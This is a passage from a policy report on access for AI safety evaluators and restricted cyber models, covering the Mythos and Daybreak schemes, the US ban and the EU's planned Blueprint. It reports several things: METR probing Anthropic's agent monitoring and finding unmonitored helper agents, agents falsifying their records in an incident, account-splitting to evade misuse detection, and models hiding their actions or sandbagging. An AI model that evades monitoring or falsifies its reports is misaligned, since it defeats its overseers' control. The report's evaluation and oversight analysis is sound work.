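SecureBio's terms are stricter. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio discloses whether removals affect its conclusions and, where it can, publishes its own report alongside the company's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar rule for evaluators working inside the company. Charnock and colleagues report that it would let the developer remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential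 material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A developer could still call a bad safety result commercially sensitive, since it can drive customers away. The rule would work better if the evaluator, or someone else outside the company, had the final say on what counts as commercially sensitive.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and science department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and the contexts to which its results apply. If an access agreement lets the developer remove this information, the report can mislead readers even if it includes every score unaltered.

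Evaluators would still face some pressure even with better publication rights. METR says it depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. In the four-company pilot, it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. During the OpenAI investigation, it worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports, but readers cannot know what a less dependent evaluator would have added.

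Evaluators need confidentiality as well. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. SecureBio forbids such training. As a further safeguard, it withholds the answers, keeps some tasks private, and compares results on those with results on the tasks it shares.

### Dangerous findings

Publishing some findings would help an attacker. SecureBio withholds such material after checking it against the BioTIER refusal set, or after consulting academics, civil society and governments. This protects the public, but fewer people can then check the evidence.

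Other findings call for urgent action by the developer. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its systems for monitoring AI agents. METR found a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what happens if Anthropic refuses to fix a problem.

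Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remains. In exceptional cases, the evaluator could go to a government. Developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who can do this. But without this option, an evaluator who found a serious danger and was bound by confidentiality might be able to tell only the company that had declined to act. Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights, so that individual evaluators can report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation.

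### Payment and research credits

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted API credits and used about $400,000 worth in six days. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other work. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses who paid.

Payment lets evaluators do work they could not otherwise afford, but it also gives them a reason to keep the client happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron's accounting fraud came to light.

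Free credits can also affect an investigation by determining which model evaluators use for analysis. METR's credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, so its investigators used Sol to analyse transcripts that included Sol's own behaviour. METR found that its AI analysts made mistakes, including missing some cases in which agents had falsified their records. It attributed the mistakes to the complexity of the material and did not suggest that Sol was protecting itself. An agreement could still reduce that concern by allowing evaluators to analyse the data with another company's model.

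Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help start. Evaluators would then depend less on any one client, but they would still need each developer's permission to test its model.

Developers also offer API credits to safety researchers more widely. Credits make queries cheaper, but they don't by themselves provide a helpful-only model, a fixed version or permission to break the normal rules of use. Adan and colleagues say credits give researchers only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. This follows partly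 from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing. Relying on a provider is still a practical concern for researchers who criticise a company and then need its support for their next study.

### Government testing

Government institutes need developers' cooperation, though not their money. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test models before release under voluntary arrangements, which *Frontier AI Auditing* counts among the deeper forms of outside access. It also reports that the institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But a developer can leave an institute out of pre-release testing, as Anthropic did with the UK institute for Mythos 5.1.

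Governments that test models together also have to agree on who does what. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record of it running a model. Kenya's contribution was substantial, but an institute that doesn't run the models may be unable to repeat or independently check a surprising result.

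### Liability and safe harbour

Testing a model's safeguards often means doing things that its normal terms of use forbid. An access agreement can authorise this for an invited evaluator, but researchers without one risk losing their accounts or being sued.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour* that would protect researchers acting in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. The proposal has a precedent in cybersecurity, where the US agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to sue.

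Contracts with a few chosen evaluators can't replace such protection, because some tests work only if the company doesn't know about them. An attacker might split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. To find out whether the company would notice, a researcher has to look like any other customer and break the rules in the same way. If the company has approved the account in advance, the test may show very little about how the company treats real attackers.

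It is difficult to decide which conduct to protect. Someone caught misusing a model could claim to have been doing research, and a broad promise not to sue could leave nobody responsible for harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends protecting only people who follow established good practice. But if the rules define good practice too narrowly, cautious researchers will keep to approved methods and miss attacks that a criminal would try.

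The idea has made slow progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* was still urging developers and governments to adopt it in January 2026, and in September Charnock and colleagues presented a contractual safe harbour as one option for agreements with embedded evaluators. Developers have been more willing to promise access to people they invite. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting outside reviewers with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access, but neither promise protects researchers who are not invited.

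Invited evaluators can create legal risks for the developer too. Once a developer shares an incident report with outsiders, a court may be able to order its disclosure, so the developer may prefer not to share it. An agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such an order, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for the report.

### When access ends

An end date limits the developer's costs and the time in which something could leak, but it can also leave work unfinished. METR ran some experiments during its earlier visits to OpenAI and could not repeat them with the fuller data available on its last visit, so parts of its report may omit relevant events.

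If an access agreement requires evaluators to delete their notes when they leave, they may have little evidence to support a finding that the company later disputes. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party keeps the material, as one way to handle sensitive notes.

After access ends, the evaluator can't check whether the developer fixed the problems or whether a later update brought them back. METR's work inside Anthropic in March was a one-off, and a follow-up is only tentatively planned. A developer that decides each time whether to invite evaluators back may invite them mainly when it expects good results. Amodei's promise of "ongoing access" would make this harder for Anthropic to do, if the agreement also limits the company's right to end that access.

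## Who in Europe can use the restricted cyber models today?

METR and other independent evaluators negotiate their access one contract at a time. Security teams have a more regular route, because Anthropic and OpenAI both run schemes that give vetted applicants a restricted model, or looser safeguards on a public one, for cybersecurity work. The first Mythos model had very few known users in Europe when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. By December, an individual security researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use its successors, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. However, neither company lists safety evaluation among the purposes it accepts.

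### Anthropic: Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release publicly because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another had gone unnoticed in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

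Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would use it for cyber defence. The 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It chose the members, though open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

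In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in some 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. New members had to meet security requirements first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many were European.

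Anthropic did not think 200 was enough, and estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had loosened safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. The program now also includes the Mythos models and has three tiers.

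| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main work | Responding to attacks; analysing malware; confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences; writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
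| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, the version Anthropic released in November. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the checks. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they have certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Everyone describes the security work they want to do.

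Applicants for Red Team Access must also show that they do this work professionally. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation, for example, or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A company's own team can offer certifications, public research or a redacted test report. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

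For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government. A European grid operator that wants to run high-risk attacks on its own control systems therefore depends on the US government as well as on Anthropic. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, so this affects few of them. In April, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind, but it still makes the decisions itself.

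Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's filters for biology and other fields stay on, and all tiers ban extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to monitor for misuse, and staff review automated warnings. Members may work on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, but need separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

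Anthropic can also turn applicants away for reasons that have little to do with their competence. It considers whether an organisation's main business is defensive, whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, and whether someone could compel it to hand over its access. The published criteria don't include a list of countries, so European applicants can't easily predict whether they will be accepted.

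### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI now runs its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, described three levels of access. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

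OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. It refused when asked to use the flaw to run a command on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the code for that attack and tested it on a practice server. OpenAI chose these examples, but they give a fair idea of what each level was meant to allow.

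The scheme now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defence, such as ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Only Red loosens the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

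Only existing users still have access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI will remove from the API in February 2027. All Red organisations may use its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Organisations describe their cybersecurity capabilities and the work they plan, and governments have their own application form. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region.

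Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they cannot pass their access on to customers. OpenAI monitors for misuse and blocks some requests even under Red. Approval alone does not exempt a user from data retention. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from network addresses on an approved list.

### Is safety evaluation an accepted purpose?

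Both companies describe work that uses the model to secure other software, whereas an evaluator wants to study the model itself. Neither company's rules list this as an accepted purpose or forbid it outright. The term "red team" can cause confusion because in AI safety it often means people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, but Anthropic's Red Team Access is for people who use the model to attack computer systems.

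An evaluator might still get access by applying as a security organisation. Anthropic accepts applications from universities and non-profits as well as companies, and individual researchers can apply for Defense Access. An approved evaluator could build its own practice networks and test how well Mythos attacks them, which looks much like permitted security research. It would learn more than from a public model with all the filters on.

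But the remaining filters, including those for biology, could still distort the results, and an evaluator who tried to bypass them could lose the account. Data retention would also expose private test questions to the developer. The schemes offer models that are already released, so an evaluator relying on them could not influence the decision to release.

OpenAI's cyber models come closest to what evaluators need because they are trained to refuse less, which makes them similar to helpful-only versions, at least for hacking. But OpenAI limits them to approved organisations doing security work. METR and Apollo Research got their access through separate arrangements.

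### April and May: Britain tests Mythos, and OpenAI makes an offer

heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Mythos Preview's first users were mainly American, but Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute test it. The British government could therefore form its own view of the model while the EU's institutions had no access. British companies were also ahead of EU companies in getting access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reports that on 16 April Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said the company would release Mythos to British financial institutions within a week.

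In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, to get ENISA into the access scheme. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the committee that her office had talked to Anthropic but still had no access.

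Some officials were less alarmed. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said at the hearing that companies were already successfully using weaker models to patch their own flaws. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the EU should not neglect basic security while it pursued one model. These points are sensible, but an agency can't learn from them what attackers with a stronger model could do.

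In the week of 11 May, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access to the company's new cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes this as a competitor positioning itself as an alternative to Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that the offer covered businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office. OpenAI did not name independent safety evaluators among these groups in its account of the offer.

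Dozens of European companies already had GPT-5.5, including Deutsche Telekom, the banking group BBVA, Telefónica, the security firm Sophos and the broker Scalable Capital, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. TechRepublic cited a report by the UK AI Security Institute to argue that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as they could with Mythos. That may be too hopeful, because an institution also needs staff who can fix the flaws a model finds.

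### June: an offer to ENISA, then an export ban

Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. Within days, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, which would make the agency the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to settle the terms. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official said the agency had no active access.

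One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. This is a reasonable concern, because an agency that uses an outside company's model to search its networks for flaws may reveal those flaws to the company.

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models built on the same technology. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to selected partners with fewer safeguards. Some press reports also call the April model Mythos 5. Three days later, the US order against foreign access led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026).

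The government feared that users could get around the models' safeguards, Fortune (2026) reports. Dozens of security experts, including staff at Nvidia, Zoom and Mercedes-Benz, warned in an open letter that the ban could leave Western networks less secure. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that a British request for relief from the ban would fail.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure organisations. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic brought the models back on 1 July. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says that Mythos 5 then remained available only to approved American organisations. The UK AI Security Institute was at least one exception. It was testing Mythos 5 in July, when the model attacked a real software project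 during an exercise.

The episode worried other governments. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul in July, asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objects instead that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. The practical difficulty for European defenders is that a foreign government can, without notice, remove a tool they rely on.

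### September: ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It waited for Mythos for more than three months after Anthropic's offer, and five after the first Mythos announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

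The US ban explains only part of that wait. It kept ENISA from using Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June, but the two sides had not agreed terms when it began, and ENISA got access ten weeks after it ended. During those months they negotiated hard over how much ENISA could use the model, according to nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond mag nieuw AI-model Mythos gebruiken* (2026), which drew on agency reports. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* says the reason for the last two months of delay is unknown. If Mythos 5 was still mostly limited to American organisations in July, US policy may have kept contributing to the delay after the ban ended, but neither Anthropic nor the Commission has confirmed this.

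It is also unclear whether the US government played any part in Anthropic's decision to exclude the UK AI Security Institute from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. ITPro reports fears of a protectionist trend among American developers, but such a trend would not mean that the government ordered the exclusion. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's questions. OpenAI had given the institute GPT-6 Astra before release that same month, so not all American developers were denying Britain early access.

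### What ENISA can do with the models

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine. This fits the agency's defensive role, but seems to leave little room for studying whether the model deceives its users or could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders do not know which safeguards are on. ENISA does not appear to have published any findings yet.

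ENISA got access to both models by agreement with the companies. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it is misleading to present ENISA's access as an early example of the Act at work, as The Next Web did. Because the companies agreed, ENISA's access is weak evidence of what the EU could obtain from a developer that refused.

ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 as of 10 September, but it may have it now. When Anthropic reorganised its scheme in October, it said that Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, which includes Mythos 5.1 and later models, without needing new approval for the models current at the time. ENISA should qualify if it joined as an ordinary Glasswing member, as Bloomberg and Techzine suggest. But it negotiated for months and may have special terms, and neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have announced an upgrade.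 It is also not publicly known whether ENISA has GPT-6 Cyber or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Commission and ENISA also plan a secure testing platform by the end of 2026 as part of their Blueprint for access to such models.

### Who is in and who is out

As of early December 2026, access depends heavily on the kind of organisation applying. In the table, "may apply" means that the company's published rules allow an application, not that the company would approve one from Europe.

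| Group | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's cyber models and looser safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | In: Mythos 5, for defence only; later versions unconfirmed | In: has received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra; later versions unconfirmed |
| AI Office | No access confirmed | Included in the May offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber; use unconfirmed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5; left out of testing before the release of 5.1 | Tested GPT-6 Astra before release, outside the cyber scheme |
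| Other government agencies | May apply for security work | May apply through a government route |
| Banks and infrastructure operators | May apply, usually for Defense Access; Anthropic planned access for UK banks in April | May apply; BBVA, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica had GPT-5.5 by May |
| Security firms | May apply; work for clients needs separate approval | May apply for internal use; Sophos had GPT-5.5 by May |
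| Academics | Universities and individuals may apply, for security work | Individuals may apply for Daybreak Blue, for security work |
| Independent safety evaluators | Out, unless they qualify through security work or Anthropic invites them separately | Out, unless they qualify through security work or OpenAI invites them separately |

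## What would the EU's planned Blueprint change, and for whom?

ENISA negotiated with Anthropic for months before it could use Mythos 5, and a European bank or research group that wants the model must apply to the company on its own. The EU wants a more predictable route to access. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen presented on 7 July, includes a "European Blueprint for structured access" among its nine measures. This guidance document will explain how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

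The Commission and ENISA set themselves an end-of-December deadline for the Blueprint. They were still preparing it in September, according to Techzine, and as of early December neither appears to have published even a draft. The July plan is therefore the best guide to the Blueprint's contents, although it covers them in about a page and leaves most details undecided.

### What the Blueprint would contain

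The European Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons for restricting a model. It objects that they often don't explain who qualifies for access or how they choose, which may leave public authorities and infrastructure operators without the tools when they need them. Outsiders do find the process hard to follow. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in July that ENISA had already gained restricted access to Mythos, two months before the Commission confirmed it. Anthropic has become more open since then, though it still does not say which countries are eligible.

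The Commission wants the Blueprint to set criteria for different types of organisation, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity providers and "research actors". The Blueprint should also explain how to identify these organisations. This may be fairly easy for infrastructure operators, because the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical sectors, already covers 18 sectors, from energy to food. The plan has no comparable starting point for researchers.

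Applicants would also have to meet security conditions, so that their access does not create undue risk. The Commission has not said what these conditions would be. They could resemble the ones Anthropic already sets, such as multi-factor authentication, or be much stricter for organisations that want a model with most of its safeguards off.

The Blueprint also includes a mechanism to speed up access for eligible organisations. The European Commission does not say who would run it, which would affect how much time it saves. If one body checked each applicant and several developers accepted the result, a hospital would not have to prove its identity and competence to each of them separately. The mechanism would save little time if each developer repeated the checks.

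Developers would also use the mechanism to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and European organisations with access to a model would share what they learned. For example, a bank that found a model raised too many false alarms could warn others before they paid for it.

The Commission does not promise early use of the model, which would be more valuable than early notice of a programme. The US government may also get access first. RUSI notes that an American executive order of June 2026 foresees a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner, with a classified threshold determining which models it covers.

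### Guidance without legal force

The Commission states that the Blueprint will add no obligations for developers, so Anthropic or OpenAI could disagree with its criteria and go on choosing users as before. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission would not propose new legislation alongside the plan and would focus on enforcing existing rules. The Record says the plan therefore has no legal force.

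Other reactions were also cool. Bertuzzi writes that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access, and that critics saw a typical EU habit of producing paperwork instead of solving hard problems. The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique called the plan "timid" in the title of its article, *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*.

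The Blueprint can't compel anyone, as its critics say, but guidance can still influence companies that want to avoid trouble with a regulator. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice gives staged access as an example of one way to do this. The European Commission wants the Blueprint to identify possible safety measures that complement this work. A developer that followed it might therefore find it easier to show the AI Office that it had addressed the risk of misuse. This is an inference, since the Commission does not say that following the Blueprint would count as compliance.

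The incentive is also weaker than it looks. The Commission wants the Blueprint to give more Europeans access, but the example it cites from the Code gives developers no reason to do that. Staged access reduces risk by keeping a dangerous model away from people who might misuse it, so a developer that admitted nobody in Europe would reduce that risk too. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these companies since August, including by fining them, but the plan does not connect those powers to the access the Blueprint will recommend.

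If developers do cooperate, organisations with little bargaining power, such as a small country's cybersecurity agency or a regional hospital, would probably gain the most. Large companies such as BBVA and Deutsche Telekom already manage without the Blueprint. Developers might also benefit if they could use one set of European criteria instead of dealing with 27 governments.

### Dependence on American decisions

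The Commission also wants the Blueprint to define what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model. The US government did this in June with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and The Record reports that it later imposed, then withdrew, other restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commission has not said how the EU would respond. A guidance document can't override a US export order, so the EU's realistic options are to press the US government for an exemption and to help users switch to another model.

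That other model could be an open-weight one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems. A European power company that had downloaded such a model could keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decided.

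It would probably be a weaker model. The European Commission says that a small number of models still have the most advanced capabilities, although open models are catching up. The company would also need enough computing power. The Commission hopes to help by opening the EU's AI Factories, its publicly supported AI computing centres, to organisations that want to run advanced models for cyber defence, but it gives no date.

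The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which several governments buy access together. They might get better terms, but a joint contract would not have kept Mythos 5 running in June.

Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued in the debate on the plan that Europe depends on others mainly for the infrastructure behind the models rather than the models themselves. Salla said Europe had strong AI research but too few frontier companies. The Record's figures support the point about infrastructure. European providers have about 15% of Europe's cloud market, down from roughly 29% in 2017, while three foreign companies have more than 70%.

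The Commission estimates that Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros to develop its own frontier AI, and that public money could cover only part of this. The plan includes €200 million for research and development and €100 million for investment in defence technology. The Record compares these sums with the roughly $125 billion that Meta alone expects to spend on capital investment this year.

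The Blueprint could therefore make American models easier to get without making Europe less dependent on them, and it might even increase that dependence. The European Commission warns against creating new strategic dependencies as Europe adopts advanced AI for cybersecurity, but a successful Blueprint would lead more hospitals and power companies to rely on models that, in the Commission's words, "others can suddenly switch off".

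Going without the models is risky too. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned companies that hackers with the latest models would test their systems and try to put them out of business. Most defenders are probably better off with a strong model they might lose than with none, provided they have practised working without it.

### The evaluation capacity and the testing platform

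Besides the Blueprint, the plan includes an EU "evaluation capacity" to assess the risks of AI models and a secure platform where organisations can try models out on cybersecurity tasks. Readers could easily confuse either one with the Blueprint.

| | Blueprint | EU evaluation capacity | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | Last quarter of 2026 | 2027 | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Responsible | Commission, with ENISA | Commission, which will launch a call to set it up | ENISA and the JRC |
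| Purpose | Helping European organisations get restricted models for cybersecurity | Assessing models' capabilities and developers' safeguards | Finding out how well models do defensive work |
| Where model access comes from | Developers, if they agree | Not specified | Participants' own keys |
| Role in AI Act compliance | Suggests safety measures | Supports compliance but cannot certify it | None intended |

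The evaluation capacity matters most for safety testing. The European Commission says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and that the EU urgently needs some of this expertise within its borders. The new capacity would measure what models can do and how well developers' safeguards work. Its evaluations could help developers meet their obligations and support the AI Office's supervision. It would not be a conformity assessment body, which certifies that products meet legal requirements.

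The European Commission expects the capacity to be operational in 2027, according to its press release. The plan leaves open whether the capacity will be a new institute, a network of existing ones or something else, and how it would get access to the models. The Commission describes it as "a European choice" for outside evaluations, which suggests that developers could choose someone else.

Separately, the Commission will propose criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code of Practice calls for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* gives 2027 as the date for these criteria, but the Commission gives that date only for the evaluation capacity.

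The testing platform is for people who want to use AI in defence. It will include *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where tests don't affect real systems. A power company could use a model to search a copy of its control systems for flaws without risking a blackout. ENISA will control access and combine the results, in coordination with the JRC. Companies that contribute their own simulated networks may receive some of the combined results.

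The platform gives participants a safe place to work, but they must bring their own access keys, the credentials that let their software use a model. An organisation that Anthropic had turned away therefore could not use the platform to get Mythos, though it could presumably test an open-weight model there. Participants also pay their own costs, use their own tools and are responsible for their own methods.

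Approved users might run into difficulties too. OpenAI, for example, would probably have to approve the platform's network addresses before anyone could use GPT-6 Cyber there through its API.

The European Commission says the platform is not for checking whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It argues that cyber defence tests and compliance evaluations answer different questions and need different skills and resources. A cyber defence test shows whether a model suits a particular task, while a compliance evaluation assesses the risks a model creates and whether its developer has reduced them enough.

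In practice the two overlap. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated power grid in three attempts out of ten. The grid's operator learns that the model could be useful for finding weak points, and a regulator learns that it could be dangerous if misused. However, the operator would normally test the model with the safeguards it will have in everyday use, while the regulator also needs to know what the model can do without them. The Commission's distinction is reasonable, but keeping relevant results from the AI Office because of it would be wasteful.

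### Would independent evaluators qualify?

The Commission's five examples of organisations that the Blueprint should cover do not include independent evaluators. The closest is "research actors". Because these are only examples, the Commission could add evaluators without contradicting its plan. But it discusses outside evaluators at length in the part about the evaluation capacity and doesn't mention them in the part about the Blueprint, which suggests that it did not have them in mind. It also limits the Blueprint to European organisations and to cybersecurity purposes. An American evaluator such as METR would therefore probably be excluded, even if it studied cybersecurity.

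How the plan would affect European evaluators depends on what they test. The plan does not settle any of the three cases below, so the answers are inferences from its wording.

One group might measure a model's hacking ability by putting it into a simulated company network and recording how far it gets without help. This group has a good claim to be a research actor, because its work is ordinary cybersecurity research and defenders would learn from the results what attackers may soon be able to do.

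Someone who reads the Blueprint strictly could still refuse this group access, because the European Commission presents it as a way to help organisations reduce the cyber risks they face, and the group is studying the model rather than protecting a network. If the group had its own key, it could use the testing platform to find out how well the model helps defenders, but not to judge whether the developer had met its legal duties. The evaluation capacity would suit the group better, since the Commission insists that this capacity must cover cybersecurity.

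A group testing for deception would find it harder to qualify. It might want to know whether a model hides its actions from users, or deliberately does badly when it recognises a test. The Blueprint's cybersecurity purpose doesn't cover deception in general, but a narrower question might fit. A bank that lets an AI agent repair its software needs to know whether the agent will claim to have fixed flaws that it hasn't. The Commission wants the testing platform to establish suitability, and an agent that makes such claims is unsuitable for the job. The group would learn about deception only in that setting, though, and a model that is honest about software repairs may not be honest about everything else.

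The evaluation capacity could address the broader question. The Commission wants it to improve understanding of systemic risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and "other areas". Deception could be one of those other areas, but the plan does not mention it.

A university studying biological risk is a research actor, but it has the weakest case for access under the Blueprint. It might want to test whether a model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus, which is not a cybersecurity question. Access through a cyber scheme would also be of little use, because Anthropic leaves its biology filters on for approved cyber users. The university's computer scientists might get access for a security project, but that would not help their colleagues in biology.

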